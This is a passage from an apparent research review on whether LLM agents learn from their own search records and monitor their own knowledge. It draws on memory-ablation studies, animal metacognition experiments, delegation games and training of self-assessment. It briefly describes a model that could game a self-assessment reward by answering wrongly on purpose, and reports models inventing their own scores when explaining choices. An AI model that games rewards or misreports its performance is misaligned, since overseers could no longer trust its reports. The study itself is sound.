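$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 200 tasks per condition and rates near 50%, this is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points.

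In Pattern A, the agent's own records beat no notes by 16 points and irrelevant notes by 13. Claim 1 therefore holds, and extra text doesn't explain the gain. But another model's records work about as well, and so do records that present failures as successes. The agent seems to pick up useful material regardless of who searched or what worked. Claim 2 remains open because that material could be a list of good websites or a better way to phrase queries. The results don't support Claim 3, although given the margin, the agent's own records could still have a true advantage of up to about 11 points.

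Pattern B also supports claim 1, with a gain of 20 points. Swapping the outcomes lowers performance by 22 points, so the agent must be using information about which attempts succeeded. This favours claim 2, which the experimenter could confirm by checking whether the queries changed. The agent also does 10 points better with its own records than with the other model's, as we would expect if claim 3 were true, but this difference only just exceeds the margin. Five conditions allow ten comparisons, and each would have a one in twenty chance of exceeding the margin even if all the conditions were equally good.

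Using the same 200 questions in every condition would help. Suppose the agent answers 30 questions only with its own records and 10 only with the other model's. The difference is still 10 points, but the margin depends only on the questions where the results differ:

$$\frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{30+10-\frac{(30-10)^2}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

The margin falls to about 6 points, and the advantage becomes much more convincing.

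Even then, Pattern B would not establish claim 3. An agent's own records may help more only because they describe moves it can make. A stronger model's record might involve writing a program to check 300 web pages, which is useless to an agent that can't write the program. The agent's own record contains only the kinds of queries it has already written, so it would do better with its own record even if it knew nothing about its abilities. To rule this out, the experimenter could rewrite the other model's records to use only moves the agent has made before. If the agent still did better with its own records, the advantage might come from information about its strengths and weaknesses.

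### Irrelevant notes and extra attempts

Researchers have run parts of this design, most often the comparison with irrelevant notes. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents worked on tasks too long for their context windows, and continued from saved notes after the scaffold cleared the context. The researchers copied each run at that point and changed only the notes. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes of the same length from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Having any notes at all therefore accounts for at most 2.6 of the 14.1 points. But these notes helped an agent finish its current task, not search better the next time.

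Relevant content also mattered in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026). Stored memories that contained the answer helped in 36.0% of cases, compared with 6.8% for matched memories that didn't contain it. This is good evidence for copying, because the agent only needs to find the answer in the memory. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test with simulated patients, agents scored higher with records of relevant cases than with the same number of records of unrelated cases.

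Irrelevant notes can affect an agent's behavior, so an experiment also needs a condition with no notes. If irrelevant notes lower the score, comparing real records only with them makes the records look better than they are. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), replacing an agent's notes with invented ones in the same format made it retrieve more information in all 20 runs, and 18% more on average than with no notes. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether a stored memory about houseplants affects which news outlets agents cite. The memory made no detectable difference across six models together, but one of them, Anthropic's Fable, cited right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often. That result may be chance, since the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

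Extra attempts explain much of the gain in some studies of reflection. *DecompGym* (2026) examined 119 cases in which an agent's first attempt to design an algorithm had failed. A single retry after reflection solved 94 of them, and a single retry from scratch solved 67. With up to ten attempts, the agent solved 970 of 972 cases with reflection and 963 from scratch. Reflection therefore reduced the number of attempts needed more than it made new problems solvable. The agent also saw its previous program when it retried after reflection, which may explain some of this reduction.

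*VRL-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents do better when they read their reflections than when they only write them. After each failure, every agent wrote a reflection, but only some saw theirs before the next attempt. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the agents that saw their reflections led by one or two percentage points on the second, third and fourth attempts. After the fifth, they had solved 49% and the others 50%. Comparing only the first and fifth attempts would have made a gain from trying again look like a gain from reflection.

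### Do agents use the content of their lessons?

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of altered experience. The researchers tampered with what agents of four existing designs had stored. They emptied raw records of past runs, shuffled the steps or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied distilled lessons, corrupted them or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

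Changing the raw records often hurt performance badly. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, one system's success rate fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when it was given irrelevant records. Replacing its lessons with symbols left the rate at 77.6%. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of their lessons.

ReasoningBank's distilled lessons had helped agents with website tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the lessons lowered the agents' success rate on every site they tested, which agrees with the original result. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or symbols worked about as well as keeping the real ones, and sometimes better. This suggests that much of the gain came from having a block of text where the lessons would be, rather than from the advice or the agent's experience.

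Each type of site had 106 to 187 tasks, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed, although the same pattern appeared with four models. The altered lessons were also poorly matched to the originals. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the corrupted lesson is still mostly readable, and the irrelevant one is much shorter than the original. An agent could follow most of the corrupted advice, so its unchanged score doesn't prove that it ignored the lesson.

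Lessons can also show no effect on average because some help and others harm. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent looking for Anker chargers in an online shop. It typed in the query without pressing Enter and saw a page of unrelated products. It then cited a lesson about missing search results and told the user that there were no Anker chargers. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found them. In this case, the agent failed because it used the content of its lesson.

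The difference between records and lessons also depends on the task. On two sets of questions that require several facts, altering either one had little effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough to answer without them. But each set had only 100 questions, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 points.

The finding that agents rely on raw records seems to conflict with the earlier studies in which raw records added almost nothing. But in one of the designs tested, the raw records also serve as worked examples of how to act in the environment, so removing them deprives the agent of instructions as well as experience.

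### Another model's records

If lessons are generic advice, lessons from another model should help an agent about as much as its own. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory built by a different model often still beat having no memory, though in some settings it helped less than memory built by the same model. Changing the set of questions hurt more than changing the model did. This looks more like Pattern A than Pattern B, because most of the benefit carries over to a model that never had the experience.

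*VibeMemBench* (2026) gave five models lessons from another model's work on the same code repositories. Four of them solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more tasks and the fifth did not change, but none of the results was distinguishable from zero. An irrelevant passage lowered the scores of the three models that received it by 0.7 to 3.4 points. The researchers had kept only tasks on which a lesson had already helped one model, which should have favoured the lessons. They didn't test these five models with lessons from their own work, so the study can't show whether those would have been better. They found that the same lesson can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A difference between the effects of a model's own records and those of another model may therefore reflect how much the model has left to learn.

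R²-Mem happens to include a similar comparison. Wang and colleagues had their evaluator write a reason and a piece of advice for each step it scored, and the small model distilled its lessons from these. Lessons based on GPT-4o's evaluations therefore came partly from a stronger model, and they worked slightly better than lessons based on a small model's evaluations. The results gave no sign that an agent gains any special benefit from diagnosing its own searches.

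### Swapped successes and failures

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model is shown false scores for its earlier work. The model attempted the same programming problem up to 50 times, with a sample of its earlier programs and their scores in the prompt. Each score was the share of tests the program passed. In one condition, the researchers inverted the scores, so a program that had passed 90% of the tests appeared to have passed 10%.

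The model improved anyway. It did slightly worse with inverted scores than with true ones, but much better than with no records. It did about as well with random scores, or with the scores left out, as with true ones. Results were similar in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave six models a fixed set of five earlier programs for each problem. The records brought no improvement in 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem. They helped in the other 147, but true scores beat both inverted and random scores in only 14 of these. That count probably understates the effect of the scores, because ties did not count as wins for true scores. If the scores made no difference and ties never occurred, true scores would have beaten both alternatives in at least a third of the 147 cases by chance. They did so in fewer than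 a tenth, so ties must have been common.

The experiments on copying gave clearer results. When one model saw no records, 16.3% of its programs matched an earlier attempt by chance. When it saw those attempts, 34.3% did. Marking every attempt as a complete failure reduced copying only slightly, as did telling the model not to repeat them. The model even became more likely to reproduce the worst program in its records. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong, matches fell to about 12%. Such summaries may therefore help an agent avoid repeating its failures, even if they have few other benefits.

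Two earlier studies found that rewards matter more. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all the gain from past predictions. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also reports worse performance without rewards, on tasks that include creative writing. The kind of task may explain the disagreement with the 2024 study. A past attempt at the same programming problem contains code that the model can reuse, whether or not the score is shown. When the model has to label each new example, a past guess is of little use without feedback on whether it was right. Swapping outcomes therefore tests for learning from success and failure only if the records can't help in some other way.

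### When the old strategy stops working

An agent that copies an old strategy should fail when the environment changes, while one that monitors its work has a chance to notice. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and small simulated services such as a calendar. An agent first completed one task, for example scheduling a meeting. The researchers then changed a detail of the service without telling the agent, such as renaming the "attendees" field to "guests", and gave the agent a similar task. The service accepted requests in the old form but ignored the parts it no longer recognised.

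In one version, the documentation did not explain what certain numbers meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, and those with experience of the current service succeeded in all of them. Agents whose experience predated a change to the service did worse than those with none, succeeding in only 23%.

Outdated experience hurt performance even when the answer was easy to find. With full documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of the experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Success with outdated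 experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Skipping a search is sensible if the agent has good reason to think it already knows the answer. These agents behaved the same whether they knew it or not, so their records changed how they controlled their searches, with no sign that they monitored their own knowledge any better. People also stick to a familiar method when a simpler one is available, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Failing this test therefore shows only that an agent didn't monitor itself on this occasion.

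Agents imitated good habits too. Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's own record with one they had written, which ended with a check of what the service had stored. With this record, 84% of agents checked their result and 88% succeeded despite the change, compared with 30% and 46% of agents given their own records. An observer could easily credit the first group with better self-monitoring, although the researchers had supplied the habit.

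### Controls that nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have used the same search tasks to compare an agent's own records, another model's records, irrelevant notes of equal length, and records with swapped outcomes. Each of the studies above includes some of these conditions, but their agents, tasks and types of record differ too much for the results to be combined.

Nobody seems to have inverted every outcome label in a set of web-search records and then had an agent distil lessons from them. That test would show whether the labels matter at all. In the closest experiment, Ouyang and colleagues gave ReasoningBank some wrong labels, which did little harm. Kwon and colleagues inverted every score, but their agents saw raw attempts at the same problem, not lessons for a new one.

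Researchers also seem not to have tested whether lessons transfer to a new kind of search. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) observes that agents with memory are mostly evaluated within a single benchmark or domain. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent inherited memory from work for a different user, whose tasks had little in common with the new ones. It did about as well as an agent that built its memory from scratch, but only when it could keep updating the inherited memory, so it may have succeeded by replacing the old lessons rather than using them. The strategies in Dream-COP did carry over unchanged from one planning problem to another, but all of these problems involved searching for programs. A stronger test would apply lessons from web searches, such as when to give up on a line of enquiry, to a search for solutions to puzzles.

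### Can reading one's own log count as self-knowledge?

Finding imitation doesn't rule out metacognition, because an agent can learn to monitor itself by imitation. A child who copies a teacher's habit of checking sums is really checking them once the result determines what the child does next. The agents that copied the check in the calendar experiment partly pass this test. Of the 97 agents that made the old mistake and then looked at what the service had stored, 94 corrected it. But in another condition, the service showed the stored entry after every request without the agent asking for it, and most of the agents that still failed had seen the wrong entry and left it as it was.

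The same applies to Laskin and colleagues' network. It was trained only to imitate, but it learned a procedure for using its own results. How a system learned a procedure doesn't settle whether the procedure involves monitoring. To settle that, one has to find out what information the procedure uses and whether changing that information changes what the system does.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). If a woman sees that her friend always leaves parties early, she concludes that he dislikes them, and she can reach the same conclusion about herself from her own behaviour. On this view, an agent that reads its own log and infers that it is bad at dates has gained self-knowledge much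 as people do.

The reply answers one objection to claim 3, that the agent has "only" read a log that anyone could read. A student who goes through her old exams and realises that she is careless with units has learned something about herself, even if her teacher could have told her. Claim 3 doesn't require the knowledge to be private. Singh and colleagues agree that inferential self-knowledge is easier to achieve, and they criticise the stronger claim that models can inspect their internal states.

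But even given this reply, not every use of a log counts as self-knowledge. The agent has to draw a conclusion about itself, and it does not do that when it copies the address of a newspaper archive. It does not do that in Pattern A either, where it benefits equally from anyone's records. The agent may be interpreting behaviour there, but nothing suggests that it treats the behaviour as its own.

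An experimenter could test this by changing only the label on a log. For example, the log might show a model often getting dates wrong when it answers from memory. An agent told that the log is its own should start searching for dates, but it has much less reason to if told that the log came from a different model with different strengths. If the agent reacts the same way to both labels, it is following generic advice. If its behavior changes with the label, it is at least using the log as evidence about itself, though a false label could lead it to a false conclusion. No published study seems to have tried this with search records.

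Carruthers's account also gives little help with claim 4. A log shows what the agent did, but not whether it is uncertain now. An agent could interpret the reasoning it has just written, but so could anyone else with the same text, and the interpretation could be wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour and believe them.

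## Testing whether a model knows when it needs to search

An agent's decisions may show whether it knows its own abilities, even if it describes them inaccurately. A person who knows she is bad at remembering dates looks them up, whatever she says about herself. Claim 3 requires a model to use this kind of knowledge when it searches. Researchers can test for it by offering the model a choice, such as answering alone or getting help, and checking whether it gets help on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Psychologists developed this method for animals, which can't describe their own thinking.

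### Animals that look first or decline a test

In an experiment published in 2001, researchers hid a piece of orange in one of two tubes in front of six apes (three chimpanzees and three orangutans). On some trials, a screen stopped the ape from seeing which tube the food went into. The ape could choose only one tube, but it could bend down and look inside first. The apes looked more often when the screen had blocked their view. On those trials, they found the food 83% of the time if they looked and 45% if they didn't, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

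In a second experiment with three tubes, chimpanzees that saw the food at their first look still kept looking in half of the trials, so their checking did not always match what they knew.

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) tested whether monkeys can tell if they remember something. A monkey saw an image and waited. On two thirds of the trials, it could then take or decline a memory test, in which it had to pick out the image it had seen. On the other third, it had to take the test. Griffin explains in *Animals know more than we used to think* that the monkey had to choose before it saw the test images, and that declining earned it a less preferred food.

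The forced tests make the experiment informative because a monkey that declined at random would do equally well on the tests it chose and the tests it was forced to take. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose, so they tended to decline tests they would have failed.

A monkey could also do this by learning a simple cue, for example that it tends to do badly on tests after a long wait. Templer and Hampton (2011) therefore changed the test in several ways in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, and their six monkeys still declined it when their memory was weak. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline the test when the experimenter has given them no image to remember. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory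 accurately both while they waited for the test and when it appeared. No single cue easily explains all of these results.

### Does the animal need to know that it doesn't know?

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept the results but think a simpler process explains them. They argue that metacognition requires a second-order representation, and controlling another mental process is not enough. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not usually called metacognition.

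On their account, an ape that didn't see where the food went is in a state like curiosity, whose content is a question about the world: where is the food? The ape's failure to recall a location triggers the question, but the ape doesn't have to represent that failure. It stops searching once looking into a tube answers the question.

They explain declining a test in a similar way. An animal imagines the likely result of each option and prefers the one that feels better. Taking the test looks promising to a monkey that still has the image in mind, but once the image has faded, the less preferred food looks better. They write that success "requires the monkey to have a memory, not to monitor its memory".

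Capuchin monkeys at first made no sensible use of an option to skip difficult trials, when there were two possible answers and guessing earned a reward half the time. When experimenters offered six answers, so that guessing rarely earned a reward, the monkeys began to skip the trials they found hard. This fits the idea that they were weighing risk.

Carruthers and Williams, with colleagues, also gave adults with and without autism an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a task in which they rated their confidence in their answers. If both tasks measured metacognition, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was almost zero. The autistic participants did as well as the others at opting out but worse at rating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there could still be two separate kinds of metacognition. Critics have replied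 that any mechanism that checks whether a planned response is likely to be correct is already a form of monitoring.

The same disagreement applies to a model that searches when it has no good answer. The lack of an answer might directly make a search more likely, without the model representing that it lacks one. Testing a model's decisions can show that its behaviour depends on its knowledge, but can't by itself show that it has a second-order representation of that knowledge.

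### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test for language models as a "Delegate Game". It has three steps:

1. In a baseline test, the model answers several hundred questions, which shows which ones it gets right.
2. In a calibration phase, the model reads a record of 50 other questions. The record contains its own answers and says whether a teammate got each question right.
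3. In the game, the model sees each new question and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

The teammate is imaginary, so Ackerman can choose how good it is. A sensible player would answer the questions it finds easy, delegate the ones it finds hard, and delegate more often to a better teammate.

The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Ackerman used each set in both multiple-choice and short-answer form, and tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

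A model could play well without any self-knowledge by delegating every question that looks hard. To allow for this, Ackerman calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third explains. Let $x$ be whether the model got a question right at baseline, $y$ whether it chose to answer in the game, and $z$ how easy the question looks. The partial correlation is

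$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a question's apparent ease correlates at 0.5 with correct answers and at 0.6 with the decision to answer. If correct answers and decisions correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation controlling for apparent ease is zero, because apparent ease accounts for all of that correlation (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). If they correlate at 0.45, the partial correlation is 0.22, which means the model is using something beyond the question's appearance.

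Ackerman removed the effects of several such cues together, including the topic, the length of the question, the type of answer and, for GPQA, how difficult people had rated the question. Where possible, Ackerman also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still had a positive partial correlation, but the highest was only 0.3, and few had a clearly positive one on all four versions of the questions. A correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% of the variation left after removing the cues.

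This measure penalizes a model for answering incorrectly even when it acted on its confidence. For models that reveal the probabilities they give to each option, Ackerman therefore used a second measure, the partial correlation between the entropy of those probabilities at baseline and the decision to delegate. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it evenly. The correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures, so today's leading models, which are more than a year newer than any in the study, may do better still.

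### Where the models went wrong

The team usually did worse than its better player would have done answering every question alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that standard, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models tended not to delegate even when their teammate had a perfect record. This bias was strongest in GPT-5 but also appeared in other OpenAI models, and Ackerman suspects it comes from their training to behave as assistants.

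Whether a model delegated a question often depended at least as much on the question's appearance as on the model's own confidence, and models sometimes misinterpreted these cues. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation were signs of questions the model was good at. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them.

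That mistake matters for claim 3, which covers knowledge of one's strengths by subject. Ackerman's partial correlations control for topic and answer type, so they leave out most of this knowledge and measure something closer to claim 4. But a model that delegates the numerical questions it is good at misjudges its strengths, and the game shows this directly.

The models' explanations were even less reliable than their decisions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified a choice by comparing the teammate's score with its own. It gave its own score as 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another, though nobody had told it how many it got right. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. These reports generally depended more on how hard a question looked, and less on the models' entropy at baseline, than their decisions in the game did.

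Ackerman considers an objection much like that of Carruthers and Williams. A model's possible answers compete with the option to delegate as it responds, so it might delegate just because no answer is strong enough, without assessing its confidence at all. In another version of the game, the model therefore had to say only whether it would answer, and saw the question again if it said yes. The effect became smaller but generally remained. Direct competition between the two outputs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though a weak answer could still influence the decision in some other way.

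### Predicting one's own answer

Ackerman's second test, the "Second Chance Game", examines whether a model knows what it will answer, which is different from knowing that it can answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It has to give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it.

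Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been lost. If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored around 0.5, so they made only about half of the extra changes they should have.

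A model could also get a positive score by choosing at random, picking an answer it considers implausible or making its choices noisier. Three checks help rule out these strategies. A model that picks at random should do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong, and one that picks implausible answers should not favour its original second choice. Added noise should raise the entropy of its answers. Among the models Ackerman could check fully, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain.

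Even these models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, whereas a person who can predict their own answers should find it easiest to avoid the ones they are sure they would give. The instruction may simply have made the original answer less attractive, which would be enough to change a close decision but not a firm one. This would also explain why the models tended to move to their second choice.

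Ackerman calls the models' metacognition "limited" because their abilities are weak, depend on context and seem to work differently from those of people. Different models did well in the two games, which suggests that judging one's confidence and predicting one's answer are separate skills. Some models may have learned in training which kinds of question they are bad at. Ackerman treats this as a possible confound because it isn't introspection, but it would be enough for claim 3.

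### Measuring whether a model knows what it knows

The simplest way to score self-assessment is to ask a model whether it knows the answer to each question and count how often it judges correctly. But this score can be high even if the model can't tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Psychologists prefer a measure of metacognitive sensitivity called type 2 $d'$ ("d prime"). The type 1 task is to answer the question, and the type 2 task is to judge whether that answer is right.

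The hit rate is how often the model says "I know" when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. Then

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the two rates are equal, $d'$ is zero, which means the model's "I know" doesn't indicate whether it knows the answer.

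Suppose that three models each answer 200 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Says "I know" when right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Says "I know" when wrong | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| Correct self-assessments | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Type 2 $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |

For Model A, $d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.8) - \Phi^{-1}(0.4) = 0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.09$. Model B responds "I know" less often but separates its right and wrong answers equally well, so it has the same $d'$. Model C's self-assessments are the most accurate, but they don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. It responds "I know" almost every time, which is usually correct because most of its answers are right.

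Real models show the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model knew each answer, so it couldn't see what it had said. The hit and false alarm rates below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Right answers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct self-assessments | Type 2 $d'$ |
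|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini had the most accurate self-assessments and the lowest sensitivity. It claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. All three models would have assessed themselves more accurately by claiming to know every answer.

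Type 2 $d'$ corrects for a general tendency to answer yes, but not for cues in the question. A model that outputs "I know" whenever a question mentions a famous person may get a high $d'$ without using any information about its own knowledge. Ackerman's partial correlations address the problem of these cues.

### Training a model to judge its knowledge

Park and colleagues then trained five small open models to better judge what they know. Their method, an evolution strategy, adds random noise to a model's weights to produce many slightly different versions. Each version answers questions and separately reports whether it knows the answers. The method then moves the original weights towards those of the versions that scored best, and repeats.

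For each question, a version earns

$$R = C + A$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer is right and $A$ is 1 if the self-assessment is correct. Each is otherwise 0. A reward for self-assessment alone would encourage cheating, because a model could give wrong answers on purpose and always say that it didn't know.

Training raised type 2 $d'$ in all five models. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the three commercial models, though it answered far fewer questions correctly than they did. Before training, it labelled as known only 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these figures were 71% and 31%.

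The models could have learned only how to respond to one form of question. To check, Park and colleagues put the original question in a new prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They counted this reply as a "no" and any other answer as a "yes". With this prompt, the same Qwen model's correct self-assessments rose from 59.9% before training to 78.1% after. The training had not used this prompt, so the skill carried over. But the share of correct self-assessments can mislead when a model's general tendency to say yes changes.

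Familiarity is harder to exclude. A model may say it knows an answer because it recognises the names in the question. Park and colleagues therefore taught a small model facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, its $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model consults its own knowledge.

But the share of correct self-assessments fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, almost exactly what the model would have scored by always answering "no". If the reported figures are right, it answered "yes" for fewer than 1% of the questions it got right, so the $d'$ of 0.65 depends on very few "yes" responses. Teaching the model the invented facts also made some of the questions familiar, so it may have recognised a question without checking whether it could recall the answer.

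Park and colleagues point out that an agent with tools has to judge what it can accomplish with them, as well as whether it knows a fact. Before a search, for instance, it has to judge whether the results are likely to help.

### Training a model to decide when to search

Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, trained models to decide whether to search. Their agent answers questions in steps. At each step, it reasons, either searches Wikipedia or relies on what it already has, and then writes a short conclusion. As with R²-Mem, whether the final answer is right is a poor guide to the quality of the individual steps.

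Sun and colleagues therefore also reward each decision according to how reliable the model's conclusion is at that point. They begin with the model's uncertainty about a conclusion $y$ of $T$ tokens, given everything in its context $c$:

$$U(y \mid c) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

The model's uncertainty is low when it gives high probability to each token $x_t$ it writes. Uncertainty alone doesn't measure reliability, because a model can be confident and wrong. Before training, Sun and colleagues had the model write 32 conclusions in each of 50,000 situations, and another model judged which were correct. They fitted a curve to these results to convert uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right, $R$.

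If the agent doesn't search, its score is

$$S = R - b$$

where $b$ is a fixed reference value that represents the model's typical reliability. If it does search, the scaffold has the model write new conclusions with and without the passages that the search found. The score is the difference in reliability:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with evidence}} - R_{\text{without evidence}}$$

With an invented reference value of 0.5, the scores might be:

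| Situation | Reliability without search | Score for not searching | Reliability with evidence | Score for searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably knows | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| The model probably doesn't know | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

The agent gets a higher score for relying on itself in the first situation and for searching in the second. Training averages these scores over an attempt and combines the average with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format.

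The table compares the result with HiPRAG, the most accurate competing method, which judges whether each search was redundant. Both methods use the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Most questions in the first three sets require one fact, while those in the other four require several.

| Question set | Accuracy, HiPRAG | Accuracy, new method | Searches, HiPRAG | Searches, new method |
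|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.2% | 74.3% | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3% | 77.7% | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PopQA | 63.2% | 66.8% | 1.57 | 1.21 |
| HotpotQA | 62.4% | 66.1% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 71.7% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1% | 35.2% | 2.27 | 2.43 |
| Bamboogle | 52.8% | 58.4% | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| All questions | 67.2% | 69.3% | 1.76 | 1.64 |

Overall, the new method was 2.1 points more accurate and used 6.8% fewer searches. It searched less on the simpler questions and more on the harder ones. In one example, the agents had to name the father of a song's performer. The trained agent first identified the performer and then searched for his father. HiPRAG's agent put everything into one query and named the father of a different musician. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained agent searched 9% more often and was only 0.1 points more accurate.

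The trained agent also varied its searching within these sets. It searched less often than HiPRAG's agent when uncertainty was low, and both searched frequently when uncertainty was high. The scores are used only in training, so when the finished agent answers a question, no outside program measures its uncertainty or triggers a search.

### What the training shows

Training on the model's own attempts improved how it controls its searches. In that sense, the model learned from its past searches, though what it learned is stored in its weights, not in notes. Its strategy also changed, since it now distributes its searches differently. It is harder to tell whether the new strategy uses the model's knowledge of its own abilities.

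The reward contained such knowledge, because Sun and colleagues measured where this particular model was reliable and rewarded it for acting accordingly. But much of that information came from outside the model. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 65.9%, compared with 61.2% without the scores for individual decisions. When the researchers calculated those scores from the model's raw confidence instead of the fitted curve, accuracy was only 61.9%, so the model's confidence was of little use until they had compared it with the correct answers. The method resembles what Liu and van der Schaar call extrinsic metacognition, because people designed the procedure that assesses the learner.

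It is less clear how the finished agent decides whether to search. It may respond to its own uncertainty, as the pattern of searches suggests. It may also have learned that questions with several parts need more searches and questions about well-known facts need fewer. Anyone can see these features by reading the question. Unlike Ackerman, Sun and colleagues did not control for such cues, and the model's uncertainty probably rises with many of them.

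Templer and Hampton tested monkeys on new versions of the task to guard against learned cues. Sun and colleagues report gains on five sets of questions that they didn't use to train the agent's decisions, but they had used three of these to fit the curve. The other two, PopQA and Bamboogle, were entirely new. The gain was 3.6 points on PopQA and 5.6 points, or seven questions, on Bamboogle. These results show that the strategy works on new questions, but a rule about how questions look could carry over to them just as well.

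An experimenter could use invented facts like Park and colleagues' to separate the two explanations. They could train an agent to decide when to search, teach it half of the facts, and then ask about all of them in similar wording. If the agent searched only for the facts it had not learned, the form of the question could not explain its choices. Carruthers and Williams could still object that having the answer was enough to prevent a search, even if the agent did not know it had the answer. Answering that objection requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

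## Testing whether a model can read its own internal states

Evidence about what happens inside a model comes from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Claim 4 requires a model's judgments about itself to depend on its activations in a way that the text in its context can't explain.

Asking a model what it is thinking isn't enough to show whether it can read its internal states. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside them. Researchers have therefore either changed a model's activations to see whether its reports change too, or measured the activations and asked the model to predict the measurement.

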